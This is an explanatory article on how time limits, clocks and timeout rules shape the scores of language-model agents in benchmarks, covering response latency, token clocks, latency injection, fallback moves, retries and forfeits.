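# Time limits in tests of language-model agents: fallback moves, timeouts and reasoning ability

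## How a time limit affects a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a language model together with software that lets it observe a situation, use tools and act repeatedly until a task ends. The model alone only turns text into more text. Researchers test agents by giving them whole tasks, such as winning a game or repairing a program, and grading the result. Many of these tests have a time limit, partly because some real jobs have deadlines and partly because computing time costs money.

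A time limit makes a bad result harder to interpret. The agent may have chosen badly, chosen well but answered too late, or given no answer in time, so that a *fallback* (a simpler method or a preset action) took its place and lost the game. All three can produce the same score of zero. To tell them apart, one first needs to know what takes up the time in a single decision.

### Tokens, reasoning models and harnesses

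Language models read and write tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. A model can read many tokens at once but must write them one by one, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. In its developer documentation, Microsoft compares the process to a loop that runs once per token.

A reasoning model writes a good deal before it answers. OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models, explains in its developer guide that such a model first generates reasoning tokens, in which it breaks the problem down and considers several approaches. One response may contain anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. OpenAI's service hides these tokens from the developer, who pays for them all the same, in money and in waiting time. An effort setting trades speed against more thorough reasoning. Developers can also cap the number of tokens, and a response that hits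 the cap may end before it contains any visible answer. (In a log this can look much like a timeout, although no clock ran out.)

The *harness* is the software that builds the model's inputs, calls the model and carries out its actions. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this agent harness from the evaluation harness, which hands out the tasks, records each attempt and grades it. To enforce a time limit, the agent harness may cut off a slow call, or the evaluation harness may stop the whole attempt. The guide also points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its harness together. This applies to speed as much as to skill, since an inefficient harness can make three calls where one would do.

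### One decision, from observation to action

One example is an agent that plays Snake, a game in which a growing snake moves around a board, eats food and dies if it hits something. The harness reads the board, writes it out as text with a list of legal moves, and sends the text to the company that runs the model, where the request is queued. The model then processes the input and produces a first token, a phase that engineers call prefill. In the next phase, decode, the model generates the remaining tokens one at a time, giving its reasoning and then a short answer such as LEFT. The harness extracts the move from the returned text and passes it to the game. If the model requests a tool instead, such as a program that computes distances, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the input and calls the model again.

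*Response latency* is the time from sending the observation to the model until the answer arrives. To a good approximation,

$$L = T_{\text{queue}} + T_{\text{network}} + T_{\text{read}} + N_{\text{out}} \times t_{\text{token}} + T_{\text{tools}}$$

where $N_{\text{out}}$ is the number of output tokens, reasoning included, and $t_{\text{token}}$ is the average time for each. If a decision takes several calls, the terms add up over the calls. Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*, divide a single request into scheduling, prefill and decode, which correspond to the queue, the reading and the product in the middle. Network and tool time come on top for anyone who measures from the agent's side.

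The time a request spends in the queue depends on other people's requests. According to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), a server that is busy half the time takes twice as long to respond as the processing alone would take. In the simplest textbook queue, response time is processing time divided by the fraction of time the server is idle, so a server that is busy 90 percent of the time takes ten times as long. The time of day at which a test runs can therefore affect how quickly the model responds. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial platform whose traffic peaks in the afternoon and evening, Universal Time, especially on weekdays.

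Reading the input usually takes little time. According to OpenAI's *Latency optimization* guide, halving a prompt cuts latency by only 1 to 5 percent, while halving the output cuts it by about half. Very long inputs are the exception, because the computation grows with the square of the length. As Agrawal and colleagues note, a prompt of 32,000 tokens needs four times the work of one of 16,000. Agents face long inputs more often than chatbots do, since many harnesses resend the history of the task at every step. Providers reduce the delay by storing the processed beginning of a prompt and reusing it.

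For a reasoning model, the product $N_{\text{out}} \times t_{\text{token}}$ tends to account for most of the time. The number of tokens depends on the model and its effort setting, while the time per token depends partly on the model (bigger ones usually run slower) and partly on how the provider runs it. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) estimates the time per token as a base cost plus terms that grow with the number of requests the server handles together and with the length of the context. The provider's choices can change the time per token severalfold. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, reported that the Chinese company Moonshot had begun selling a faster hosted version of the same Kimi K2 model, advertised at 40 tokens a second instead of 10. *Service speed* is how fast a given provider and its hardware run a model, as distinct from how well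 the model reasons.

An agent's tools can take anywhere from milliseconds to hours to run, and published speed figures often leave this time out. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks hosted models, excludes it in its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm also measures from a single Google Cloud region, so an agent running elsewhere will have a different network delay.

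Suppose a model generates 4,000 reasoning tokens at 100 tokens a second, which takes 40 seconds. The answer would arrive within a 90-second limit, even after some queueing, but it would miss a 15-second limit, however good the move. The assumed speed is realistic. Artificial Analysis listed the fastest setting of Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model of 2026, at 69 tokens a second, and the same reasoning would take 58 seconds at that speed. At Kimi K2's two speeds, it would take 100 or 400 seconds, too long even for the 90-second limit.

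To get under 15 seconds, the provider could serve the model at about 270 tokens a second, which would leave its reasoning unchanged. Alternatively, the model could generate fewer than 1,500 tokens, but it might well choose a different move.

### Where the limit sits

A *move timer* limits the time for one move or one phase of a turn, like the 15- and 90-second limits above. A *task timeout* limits the time for a whole task, and the harness stops the agent when that time runs out. With a one-hour timeout, an agent that spends 40 seconds on each step can complete 90 steps. If the task needs 100, the agent fails even though no single step was unusually slow. Under a task timeout, an agent can spend ten minutes on a plan and then hurry through the rest, which a move timer prevents unless the rules let unused seconds carry over.

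With a *live clock*, the environment keeps changing while the agent reasons, so a delay matters even without a deadline. With a *paused clock*, the environment stands still until the agent responds. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, observe that many simulators pause during the model's call, and they argue that this can make the agent look better than it is. Their remedy is to apply a live clock after the call. They measure how many seconds the decision took and then advance the simulator by the number of frames that would have passed in that time. At 30 frames a second, a 40-second answer advances it by 1,200 frames. Other tests, including *Realtime-Bench* (2026), use a *token clock*, which advances simulated time according to the number of tokens the model generates, so the speed of the service running the model doesn't affect how much time passes.

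In pseudocode, the paused and live versions of an agent's loop differ by a few lines:

```
PAUSED CLOCK (synchronous)        LIVE CLOCK (real-time)

repeat until the game ends:       repeat until the game ends:
    observe the state                 observe the state
    call the model                    call the model
    wait for the answer               wait one fixed interval
    action = answer                   if an answer is ready:


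action = answer
                                      else:


action = PRESET
    apply the action                  apply the action
```

Time cannot run out in the synchronous loop. In the real-time loop, the environment moves on after each interval whether or not the agent has answered, and if it hasn't, the `else` branch supplies an empty or preset action. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) use presets that fit the game. The player keeps moving in the same direction in Snake and in Freeway, a road-crossing game, and stands idle in the cooking game Overcooked. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) use a null action, which means the environment changes without any action from the agent. They add that the real-time loop becomes the synchronous one if the interval is long enough.

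No preset is neutral. Going straight ahead is a decent policy on an open board and a fatal one next to a wall. (A test can also put a random move, a conventional game-playing program or an outright loss in that branch, depending on its rule for expired time.)

The pseudocode does not specify what happens to reasoning that is unfinished when the interval ends. Suppose the interval is 15 seconds and the model needs 40 seconds to answer. If the harness lets the model continue, it submits the preset move at 15 and 30 seconds and the model's answer at 45. If the harness discards the unfinished text and restarts the model from each new observation, the model never answers. Every move in the game is then the preset move, and the score is what the preset move would earn without the model.

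### Right when observed, wrong when applied

In the case where the model carries on, the answer arrives after 40 seconds and takes effect after 45. The 45 seconds are the *action age*, the time from an observation until the action based on it takes effect:

$$A = t_{\text{applied}} - t_{\text{observed}}$$

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces this quantity alongside response latency because the two can differ. A faster model doesn't remove the time the harness needs to build the input and decode the answer, or the time the answer may then have to wait for the next tick of the game.

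In the paper's Snake example, turning left is safe on the board at tick 201. But the snake moves once every 667 milliseconds, and the model takes 824 milliseconds to respond. By the time the turn takes effect, the snake has moved further down, and turning left steers it into a fatal decoy at tick 203. The choice was sound for the board the model received, but someone who watched only the last few frames would see the agent turn into an obvious hazard and would probably blame its reasoning.

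In another example, the Nintendo character Mario keeps moving towards an enemy under the previous command while the model works out that he should jump. The correct command arrives after the collision, too late to help, but it doesn't cause the harm as the late answer in Snake did.

Schneider and colleagues call reasoning from outdated information the stale state problem. The harm depends on how fast the environment changes. Had the snake moved once every two seconds, an answer in 824 milliseconds could have taken effect on the next move. In most coding tasks nothing changes while the agent reasons, so action age does no harm and only the task timeout matters. The harm also depends on the harness. Schneider and colleagues feed new observations to the model while it reasons, and the Snake harness of Pan and colleagues lets the model choose when to turn as well as which way.

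### What a timed score can mix

An agent that wins with a paused clock but loses under a 15-second limit may have lost for several reasons, and the score alone is not enough to tell them apart. The result depends on reasoning quality, meaning how good the chosen action was for the state the model received. It also depends on the length of the reasoning, service speed and harness overhead, which is the time the harness spends preparing inputs, making extra calls and waiting to apply an answer.

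*ARE* (2025), which presents a platform for testing agents in simulated environments, classes inference speed as an intrinsic property of the model and server failures as infrastructure faults. This seems to attribute too much to the model, because speed also depends on the provider. With a 15-second limit, Kimi K2 could pass a test when served at 40 tokens a second and fail the same test at 10.

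The last factor is the quality of the fallback, which does not depend on the model. A model can do well without ever answering in time if the fallback is strong, but a single late move can make it fail if the fallback is weak.

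## Deciding whether speed should count, and choosing a clock to match

Before setting a time limit, an evaluator has to decide whether the score should measure how well a model reasons with all the time it needs or how much a complete system gets done before a deadline. These two measures require different clocks. Designers of tests for people have faced the same choice since at least the 1930s, and some of their distinctions are useful for agents too.

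### Speed tests and power tests

In 1950, the psychologist Harold Gulliksen drew the classical distinction between speed tests and power tests. A pure *speed test* has more items than anyone could finish, all so easy that everyone would get them right. The score is the number of items completed in a fixed time or, equivalently, the time taken to complete a fixed number. A pure *power test* has a fixed number of items of varying difficulty and no time limit, and the score is the number of correct answers. A typing test is close to a pure speed test, and a take-home mathematics exam to a pure power test.

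Van der Linden (2009), in *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*, argues that every real test is a hybrid of a speed test and a power test. People make mistakes even on easy items, and a power score treats two people as equal even when one needed half the time. The remedy is to record, for each person and item, whether the person completed it, whether the answer was correct, and how long it took. An agent test can record the same three things, but a log that contains only a zero for a late answer loses two of them.

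Response time is also not the same thing as speed. In van der Linden's example, one person adds 375 and 229 in 9 seconds, and another takes 13 seconds to add the same two numbers plus 58 and 79. The second person may well have worked faster, because the longer sum takes more work. A model of response times therefore needs a parameter for the work in each item as well as one for the speed of each person. In its simplest form, the pair of models looks like this:

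$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}} \qquad\qquad E(\ln t) = \beta-\tau$$

In the equation for correctness, $\theta$ is the person's ability and $b$ the item's difficulty. In the equation for time, $t$ is the response time, $\beta$ the amount of work in the item and $\tau$ the person's speed, all on a logarithmic scale because response times have a long tail of slow answers. The model estimates ability and difficulty from the answers, and speed and amount of work from the times. A second level of the model describes how these quantities vary together, so it can show whether abler people also work faster. Difficulty and amount of work need separate parameters because renaming a function in 300 files is easy but takes a long time, while a one-line fix for a subtle bug can be hard.

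A person who hurries gets fewer answers right. Van der Linden stresses that this trade-off between speed and ability occurs within a person, so researchers can demonstrate it only by making the same person speed up or slow down. Test scores therefore rank people by ability only if everyone works at the same speed. Otherwise the scores also reflect how fast each person chose to work.

This experiment is easy with reasoning models, because the effort setting changes how long the same model thinks. *Realtime-Bench* compares effort settings on web tasks and games that did not change while the model worked. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 42 percent of the tasks at low effort and 58 percent at high effort, and Claude Opus 5 went from 62 to 70 percent. If one model is tested at low effort and another at high effort, the gap between their scores can therefore reflect the settings as well as the models.

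Unlike a person, who can answer sooner only by working differently, a model can also run on faster hardware. Shorter reasoning gives up some ability for speed, while faster hardware delivers the same answers sooner. A single speed parameter would not separate these effects, so an evaluator who borrows the psychometric model should log tokens as well as seconds.

*Controlling individuals' time spent on task in speeded performance measures* (Goldhammer and Kröhne, 2014) discusses three ways to keep people's choice of speed from distorting their test scores: limits imposed during the test, limits applied afterwards to the recorded times, and statistical models of response time. Applying a limit afterwards takes almost no extra work in an agent test that logs latency. The evaluator marks every answer that took more than 15 seconds as wrong, then rescores with a 30-second limit. But this works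 only for separate questions. In a game, a late move changes everything after it, and an agent that knew about the limit might have reasoned more briefly.

### The case for counting speed

Some tasks don't wait. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, express this as a difference between two reward formulas:

$$r_{\text{tolerant}} = \sum_t R(a_{t+\Delta_t} \mid c_t) \qquad\qquad r_{\text{sensitive}} = \sum_t R(a_{t+\Delta_t} \mid E_{t+\Delta_t})$$

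Here $\Delta_t$ is the time the agent spends on a decision and $a_{t+\Delta_t}$ is the resulting action. In a task that tolerates delay, the action's value depends on $c_t$, the information the agent had when it started to think, while in a latency-sensitive task it depends on $E_{t+\Delta_t}$, the state of the environment when the action arrives. If the clock is paused while the agent thinks, every task looks as if it tolerates delay.

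Kang and colleagues built two tests in which response time affects the score. In a simulation of high-frequency trading, all agents receive the same market data at one-second intervals. When a profitable gap between buying and selling prices opens, the simulator ranks the agents by response time and gives the faster ones better prices. The other test is the fighting game Street Fighter, where agents with response times only 20 percent shorter consistently beat slower ones. In both tests, results improved as the agents became faster, but only up to a point. The fastest models did worse because they were so small or so heavily compressed that they made poorer decisions.

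Speed should arguably count in tasks without danger or competition too, because users experience the delay of the whole system. Someone who asks an assistant to rebook a flight waits the same 40 seconds whether the cause is long reasoning, a crowded server or an inefficient harness. A score that leaves out these delays is of limited use to a buyer and gives the harness's developer no reason to make the harness faster.

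### The case against

The main objection is that service speed can change even if the model doesn't, as it did when Kimi K2 got a faster hosted version. A score under a live clock therefore describes one deployment during one period and can go out of date within weeks.

Sometimes the cause of a delay has nothing to do with AI at all. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) describes 360 test runs of models on a single Apple computer. For every request, the log contains the time by the wall clock and the time reported by the software that ran the model. The two normally agreed to within a minute. For one request, however, the wall clock showed 3,166 seconds and the model's server 435, and for another they showed 3,228 and 811. In the latter case, the operator confirmed that the computer had been asleep with its lid closed for about 41 minutes. No other request in the set took longer than 1,121 seconds. A limit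 of half an hour per request would have failed exactly these two, and without the second measurement the failures would have looked like overlong reasoning. (The actual limit was over six hours for each run, so neither request failed, and the evaluators left both runs out of their time comparisons.)

The time per token also depends on the model, which weakens the objection, and a big model's slowness is a real drawback. Some methods of speeding up a model also alter it. Kang and colleagues note that storing a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 can double its speed with almost no loss of quality. Using 4 bits can quadruple the speed but often damages the output badly. A provider's faster version may therefore reason slightly differently from the slower one.

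### A pedestrian and a proof

A concrete task makes both arguments clearer. *RT-Safe* (2026) tests agents on a task close to driving, in which they steer through simulated scenes with pedestrians and vehicles. In its static mode, the simulator pauses while the agent decides. In its real-time mode, the scene may keep moving. In one recorded run, the agent received feedback that it had collided with a pedestrian while deciding. Its next decision left it exposed to the moving scene for another 5.83 seconds, long enough for a pedestrian to cross a two-lane road.

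On such a task, speed has to count if the score is meant to measure whether the vehicle is safe. A faster computer would raise the score without improving the model, but it would also make the vehicle safer, so the score ought to rise. This is a problem only if the score is presented as a fact about the model. To find out whether the model understands traffic, an evaluator can pause the simulator, as long as nobody then reads the result as a measure of road safety. A clean comparison may require changing more than the clock. *RT-Safe* also changes the instructions, adding advice to prefer shorter actions in the real-time version.

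A mathematical proof is at the other extreme. The theorem doesn't change while the model works on it, and a proof that took nine hours is as correct as one that took nine minutes. Kang and colleagues put mathematics among the tasks that tolerate delay, together with writing code and recommending products. The argument from whole systems still applies to some extent, since somebody pays for the nine hours. But the evaluator can meet it by publishing time and cost next to the score. If slow proofs lost points instead, a reader could no longer tell a model that can't prove the theorem from one that can prove it overnight. (A contest with a fixed duration is an exception, because there the time is part of the task.)

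Even a power test has to end at some point. *Setting time limits on tests* shows how to choose the limit in advance. A model of response times gives the probability that a test taker runs out of time, and the designer picks a limit that keeps this probability low enough. For a set of proofs, one could time a few trial runs and choose a limit that perhaps one attempt in a hundred would reach. Delay is also acceptable in many coding tasks, but experts disagree about how much time to allow, and the team behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, has changed its view.

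### What each clock counts

Once the purpose of the score is settled, the choice of clock is mostly a matter of what should use up the agent's time.

| Clock | What uses up the agent's time | What costs the agent nothing | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock limit | Every second until the answer, including queues, network and retries | Nothing | A job with a deadline, tested on the system that will do it |
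| Paused clock with a step limit | Each action | Reasoning of any length | Quality of decisions, as in a power test |
| Live clock | Every second, while the environment keeps changing | Nothing | A deployed system in a changing environment |
| Token clock | Each generated token, at one rate for all models | Service speed, queues and network; often also reading and tools | Versions of one model that reason for different lengths of time |
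| Injected latency | The measured decision time, added to the game afterwards | Whatever the measurement leaves out, such as the network | A changing environment, without the accidents of the connection |
| Fixed charge per turn | Each turn, at the same price | Extra reasoning within a turn | Long jobs in which the agent mostly waits for other people |

A wall-clock limit and a live clock both count real seconds, but slow answers have different consequences under each. Under a 15-second limit, an answer after 14 seconds is as good as one after 2. With a live clock, the later answer may be much worse because the environment has had 12 more seconds to change.

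A step limit restricts how much an agent does more than how long it takes. An agent allowed 43 actions should think as hard as possible before each one, since thinking doesn't count toward the limit. Its score may then come from an effort setting that no one would use in a live game.

The fixed charge is a compromise between free reasoning and measured time. *CoworkerBench* (2026) simulates a working day in an organization, with colleagues who reply after a delay and deadlines that can pass. Every turn the model takes costs 30 simulated seconds, whichever model it is and however many tool calls the turn contains. Most of the day goes by while the agent chooses to wait. Such a clock still punishes an agent for taking many turns, but a slow model doesn't lose the whole morning to its own reasoning. (The designers treat measured latency or token counts as an optional extra pressure.)

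Scores can depend heavily on how much time the test counts for each action. *ARE* ran the same time-sensitive tasks twice, once counting measured generation time and once counting a flat one second per action. GPT-5 at high effort completed none of the tasks with measured time and 34.4 percent with the flat second. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 8.2 to 26.7 percent. Both models date from 2025, but the effect applies to any model that reasons for a minute before each step.

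### The token clock

The idea behind a token clock is that the number of generated tokens predicts how long an answer takes. One can derive it from the ordinary formula for response time. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) gives this formula in a compact form:

$$L = \phi + \frac{n}{\rho}$$

where $\phi$ is the wait for the first token, $n$ the number of tokens generated and $\rho$ the number generated per second. For a long answer, the wait for the first token is small compared with the rest, so it can be dropped. What remains is $L \approx n/\rho$, or the number of tokens multiplied by the time per token. The decisive step is to replace each model's own speed $\rho$ with a common rate $\kappa$:

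$$\Delta t = \frac{n}{\kappa}$$

*Realtime-Bench* sets $\kappa$ at 64 tokens per simulated second and counts the reasoning as well as the final action. A 4,000-token decision therefore takes 62.5 simulated seconds, whether the provider's server is idle or overloaded. The rate roughly matches practical generation speeds and allows an action and a sentence or two of reasoning within one simulated second.

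Wen and colleagues, who use a token clock in their Real-Time Reasoning Gym, tested how well tokens approximate seconds on DeepSeek's commercial service. Each extra token added 0.0473 seconds, and a straight line accounted for 99.86 percent of the variation in running time. But this fit uses totals for whole games, where fast and slow moments average out over thousands of tokens. A single answer of a few seconds can stray much further from the line. The fit also covers only one provider and one family of models.

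The approximation is much rougher across models. In a game of Gomoku (five in a row) in *Realtime-Bench*, Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 1,501 tokens on its first move. At about 120 tokens a second, this took 12.52 seconds and exceeded the 10-second move limit. The token clock would have counted 23.5 seconds, nearly twice the real delay. For a model served at 10 tokens a second, it would have counted the same 23.5 seconds when the real delay was about 150. The token clock deliberately treats fast models as slower than they are and slow models as faster, so its results don't predict what would happen in use.

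Different tokenizers add another distortion. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and each model family has its own. Suppose one tokenizer turns a passage of reasoning into 800 tokens and another turns it into 1,000. At 64 tokens a second, the passage would take 12.5 simulated seconds with the first and 15.6 with the second. Under a 15-second limit, only the first agent would answer in time, although both had written the same words. Wen and colleagues warn that comparisons between models may be unfair for this reason, and because the models' architectures differ. They use their token clock to compare agent designs within one model or model family, which avoids most of the problem.

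The choice of token rate also affects the results. When *Realtime-Bench* varied the rate at low effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 30 percent of tasks at 32 tokens a second and 62 percent when tokens took no time, while Kimi-K3 rose from 22 to 60 percent. Claude's lead shrank from eight points to two, though neither model had changed. An evaluator who uses a token clock should probably report results at several rates.

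*Realtime-Bench* includes two streaming models, which can take in a continuous flow of input and respond quickly. At high effort, GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live ranked third and joint fourth of six models by real time, but fifth and sixth by token clock. The researchers infer that fast service may have contributed to the better ranks, and they regard the token clock as the more direct comparison of decisions under time pressure. That is fair if the question is how well a model uses its tokens. But low latency is the reason for building a streaming model, and some of its speed may come from the model's own design, so the token clock may also exclude part of what the developers achieved.

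A token clock also has practical problems. It needs token counts, and *Realtime-Bench* had to leave out two models that return a choice directly and don't report them. An agent that calls several models in parallel uses more tokens without taking more time, so the designer has to decide whether to count every call or only the longest. If the clock doesn't count tool use, an agent can save time by having a program search for a good move.

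### Measured latency in a paused game

In latency injection, Zheng et al. pause the simulator during the model call and then advance it by the time the decision took. This counts the model's real speed but not the simulator's. It is useful when a simulator can't run in real time or when the evaluator wants to exclude some delays. *ARE*, for instance, leaves out time lost to repeated server errors.

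The designer decides what happens during the added seconds. In the rescue simulation of Zheng et al., the agent stands still while the scene changes around it. *Roboclock* (2026), a benchmark for robots, saves the state of the simulation when the robot makes its observation, pauses the physics, and then replays the missing time with the robot still carrying out its earlier commands. The measured latency includes the time spent processing the observation and choosing an action, but not rendering the scene. The designer's choice matters for a robot with a moving arm, because an arm that stops for two seconds may be safe where one that keeps moving would hit something.

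*OmniGameArena* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses latency injection in some of its twelve purpose-built video games. Agents see images of the game and return short sequences of keyboard and mouse commands. With the paused clock, the game stops during the model call and the action is applied to the state the model saw. In the latency-controlled mode, the game also stops during the call, but it then runs for the measured length of the call, say 16 seconds, with the agent idle before the action takes effect.

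The measurement is supposed to cover only the model's own computation, as reported by the server. Only four of the twelve agents met this requirement: Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. For the others, the available timings also included queueing, network transfer, retries or delays in the calling software, and Lin and colleagues considered it unfair to add those to the game. The rule makes the remaining comparison cleaner, but it leaves Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest agents with the paused clock, without a latency-controlled score.

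The effect of the delay is easiest to follow in SoloCraft, a game in which one agent collects, prepares and delivers items before time runs out.

| Agent | Actions per game, paused → delayed | Score, paused → delayed | Score per action, paused → delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43 → 8 | 0.252 → 0.052 | 0.0059 → 0.0065 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 → 17 | 0.228 → 0.080 | 0.0053 → 0.0047 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43 → 19 | 0.124 → 0.072 | 0.0029 → 0.0038 |
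| GPT-5.4 | 43 → 28 | 0.084 → 0.040 | 0.0020 → 0.0014 |

GPT-5.5, the slowest of the four, fell from first place to third. Each of its actions was worth as much as before, but it had time for only eight. Lin and colleagues conclude that the loss comes overwhelmingly from the smaller number of actions. This is convincing for GPT-5.5 but less so in SharedFloor, where two copies of a model fill orders together. There, the score per action fell by half or more for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, possibly because an order takes several actions and earns nothing if it is unfinished at the deadline.

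In games that require quick reactions, the number of actions explains less. GPT-5.5 dropped from 0.464 to 0.056 in MonsterShoot, where it has to aim at moving enemies. In LastStand, where the floor falls away tile by tile, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 actually did better with the delay. The best policy in that game is to stand nearly still, and an agent that is idle while the added time passes stands still whether it wants to or not. (With five games for each result and a wide spread between them, some of the improvement may be chance.)

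Lin and colleagues also had the four agents play each other in MidlineClash, a race to deliver resources. Each player completed about 42 actions a game with the paused clock and about 18 with the delay, which turned many matches into low-scoring draws. The change was clearest when GPT-5.5 played Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 won all ten games with the paused clock, by scores such as 8–0 and 11–1. With the delay, it won five, lost three and drew two, with scores such as 1–0 and 0–0, and the average score per player fell from 0.121 to 0.016.

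The researchers attribute this to the change of clock, not to a change in ability. They add that delay in a symmetric game mainly narrows the margins and gives chance a larger role, without changing the agents' ranking. GPT-5.5 still had the highest average win rate as first player, 0.60 compared with 0.07 for GPT-5.4, even though it took about 16 seconds per decision and the others took 4 to 7.

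The statement about ability is sound, because the same models played in both modes and only the time they had to use their skill was reduced. The statement about the order of the agents has less support. If two equal players had eight decisive games, the chance that a given one of them would win five or more is over a third, so the delayed match is weak evidence of which agent was better. Lin and colleagues also explain the mild effect by saying that both sides have the same delay, which is hard to reconcile with decision times of 16 seconds on one side and 4 to 7 on the other. If the game does impose the same delay on both players, the faster agent gets no benefit from its speed, and the result can't show who would win if each could move as soon as it was ready.

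## Setting the rule for what happens when time runs out

A test with a time limit needs a rule for what happens when an agent doesn't answer in time. The harness may play a move for the agent, give the model another chance, or end the attempt and score it. The same late answer can lower the score by half a percentage point under one rule and lose the agent the whole game under another, so the choice of rule can determine which of two agents ranks higher.

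### Moves made in the agent's place

A fallback move lets the game continue when the agent runs out of time. The simplest fallback continues what the agent was already doing, as when Wen and colleagues let the snake keep moving in the same direction. If the harness repeated the last command instead, a snake that had just turned left would turn left again and soon go in circles. Continuing the same action favours slow agents when a good action stays good for a while, such as keeping to a lane on an empty road. Unless the harness marks the fallback in the log, it looks the same as a deliberate decision to carry on.

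A rule that makes agents do nothing when time runs out favours slow agents where waiting is safe, as on the collapsing floor of LastStand, and hurts them where an opponent can use the time. *Legal Is Not Good* (Lucca, 2026) applies such a rule in hexfolk, a two-player strategy game that Lucca wrote for the test. A turn consists of several actions and normally ends when the agent plays "end turn". If the model doesn't reply within 60 seconds, names an illegal action or still can't be reached after three retries, the referee plays "end turn" for it and logs the failure.

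The log entry is essential because agents also choose "end turn" themselves about once a turn. In one early run, the accounts for two of the models ran out of credit, and the referee kept playing "end turn" in place of the failed calls. Anyone who saw only the moves would have concluded that the models played passively. Lucca discarded the run, repeated the whole batch and changed the harness to stop at the first out-of-credit error.

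Other tests play a random legal move. The language-model agent in *VGC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of competitive Pokémon battles, picks a random action if the model's reply has the wrong format. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), which tests strategic reasoning in games played for chips, the engine does so if neither a strict nor a lenient parser can find a legal action in the answer. It records each case. Seven of the twelve models never needed the fallback, and the highest rate among the others was 0.33 percent of moves. (Both rules deal with unreadable answers, but a late answer could trigger the same substitution.)

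A random fallback move penalizes a competent model, but it would probably have helped some of Lucca's. He tested two small models, with 8 and 3 billion parameters, that picked from a numbered list of legal actions. In 50 games each against a player that moved at random, they won only 10 and 2 percent, so the more often they timed out, the more a random fallback would probably have raised their scores. When the same models wrote their moves as free text, they lost every game to the random player, but about 98 percent of their decisions were malformed or illegal, so those results reflect the "end turn" rule more than the models' choices.

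A heuristic is a simple hand-written method that can be much stronger than random play. Lucca's heuristic is a priority list of a few lines (capture if possible, then make a winning attack, and so on), and it beat the random player in 98 percent of 200 games. The better the heuristic, the more the rule favours agents that often run out of time.

A heuristic can also affect results when it replaces the opponent. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) present XiangqiBench, a set of 119 Chinese-chess endgames in which the agent plays a strong engine and can force checkmate. If the engine rejects a position or returns an error, a rule-based program with a shallow search moves instead. This program made almost every move for the defence in two of the positions, which produced 39 of the 178 wins by agents with a full view of the board. The records give the type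 of defender only at the start of a trial, so Chai and colleagues had to infer from the engine's rejections which program had made each move.

The harness can also hand the decision to a smaller, faster model. This favours slow agents with a good substitute, and the score then reflects both models. *PsyBer-Agent* (2026), which simulates users of recommender systems, reverses the order. It lets a small, fast policy make most decisions and calls a large model if the policy produces no valid one. The large model was used for about 0.6 percent of decisions, and a random action for about 0.04 percent. Readers can reconstruct a hand-over only if the log names the model that answered each time, since the name in the configuration file stays the same.

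### Retries and last chances

A retry gives the model a second attempt at the same decision. Pausing the clock during retries favours agents on unreliable services, because their failures don't use up any of their time, while leaving it running favours agents fast enough to fit two attempts into the limit. Some harnesses keep only the final attempt, so two calls and a server fault appear in the log as one slow answer.

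*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares several agent frameworks that run the same model but handle failed calls differently. The nanobot framework retries three times, after delays of 1, 2 and 4 seconds. Agent-Zero retries up to twice, and the benchmark adds no retries for ZeroClaw. A five-second server fault could therefore cause only a short delay in one framework and end the episode in another.

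*Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes a more limited fallback for agents that play the board games Go and Hex using programs they write. If a program runs past the tool timeout, the agent gets one final call, in which it can only inspect the position, list the legal moves and submit one. If it submits no move, it forfeits the game. This rule helps an agent that judges positions well but writes slow code, and the model still chooses the move. The harness should mark such moves, because the agent made them without its usual tools.

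### Forfeits, zeros and unfinished work

A *forfeit* is a loss imposed by rule, whatever the position. It favours agents that are reliably fast over agents that are fast on average, since one long pause is enough to lose the game. *PokéChamp* (2025), an agent for Pokémon battles, played people under such a rule. Each player had two and a half minutes for the game, plus up to 15 seconds per move, and lost immediately when time ran out. The agent lost about a third of its games this way. A forfeit is usually clear from the trace, but a result recorded only as "loss on time" doesn't show whether the agent was winning.

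Scoring a timeout as zero has the same effect in tasks that have no opponent. PAST-Bench tests whether personal assistants get better at tasks by using what they saved in earlier sessions. It has 204 episodes in 26 families. Each agent attempts them with and without access to its saved state, and the main result is the difference between the two scores. The usual limit is 300 seconds per episode. An episode that times out or crashes scores zero, and Xue and colleagues don't run it again. An agent that was one sentence short of the answer therefore gets the same score as one that did nothing or one whose software crashed.

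The timeout rule matters more when episodes run close to the limit. In the Hermes framework, an episode took Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 27 seconds and Kimi K2.6 an average of 258, a difference Xue and colleagues attribute to slower responses from the service. Some of Kimi's episodes probably ran out of time, since its average was so close to the 300-second limit. Agent-Zero, which splits tasks among several sub-agents, exceeded 300 seconds often enough that it was given a limit of 1,200 seconds instead.

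Zeros can also distort a difference between scores. Suppose a family's score is the average of four episodes, and a timeout turns one result of 0.7 into zero. The family's score drops by 0.175, which is more than the average benefit of saved state for one model, MiniMax-M2.7 in Hermes (0.13). Averaged over 26 families, a single timeout hardly matters. Timeouts would matter if they were more common on one side of the comparison, for instance because looking things up in saved notes takes time.

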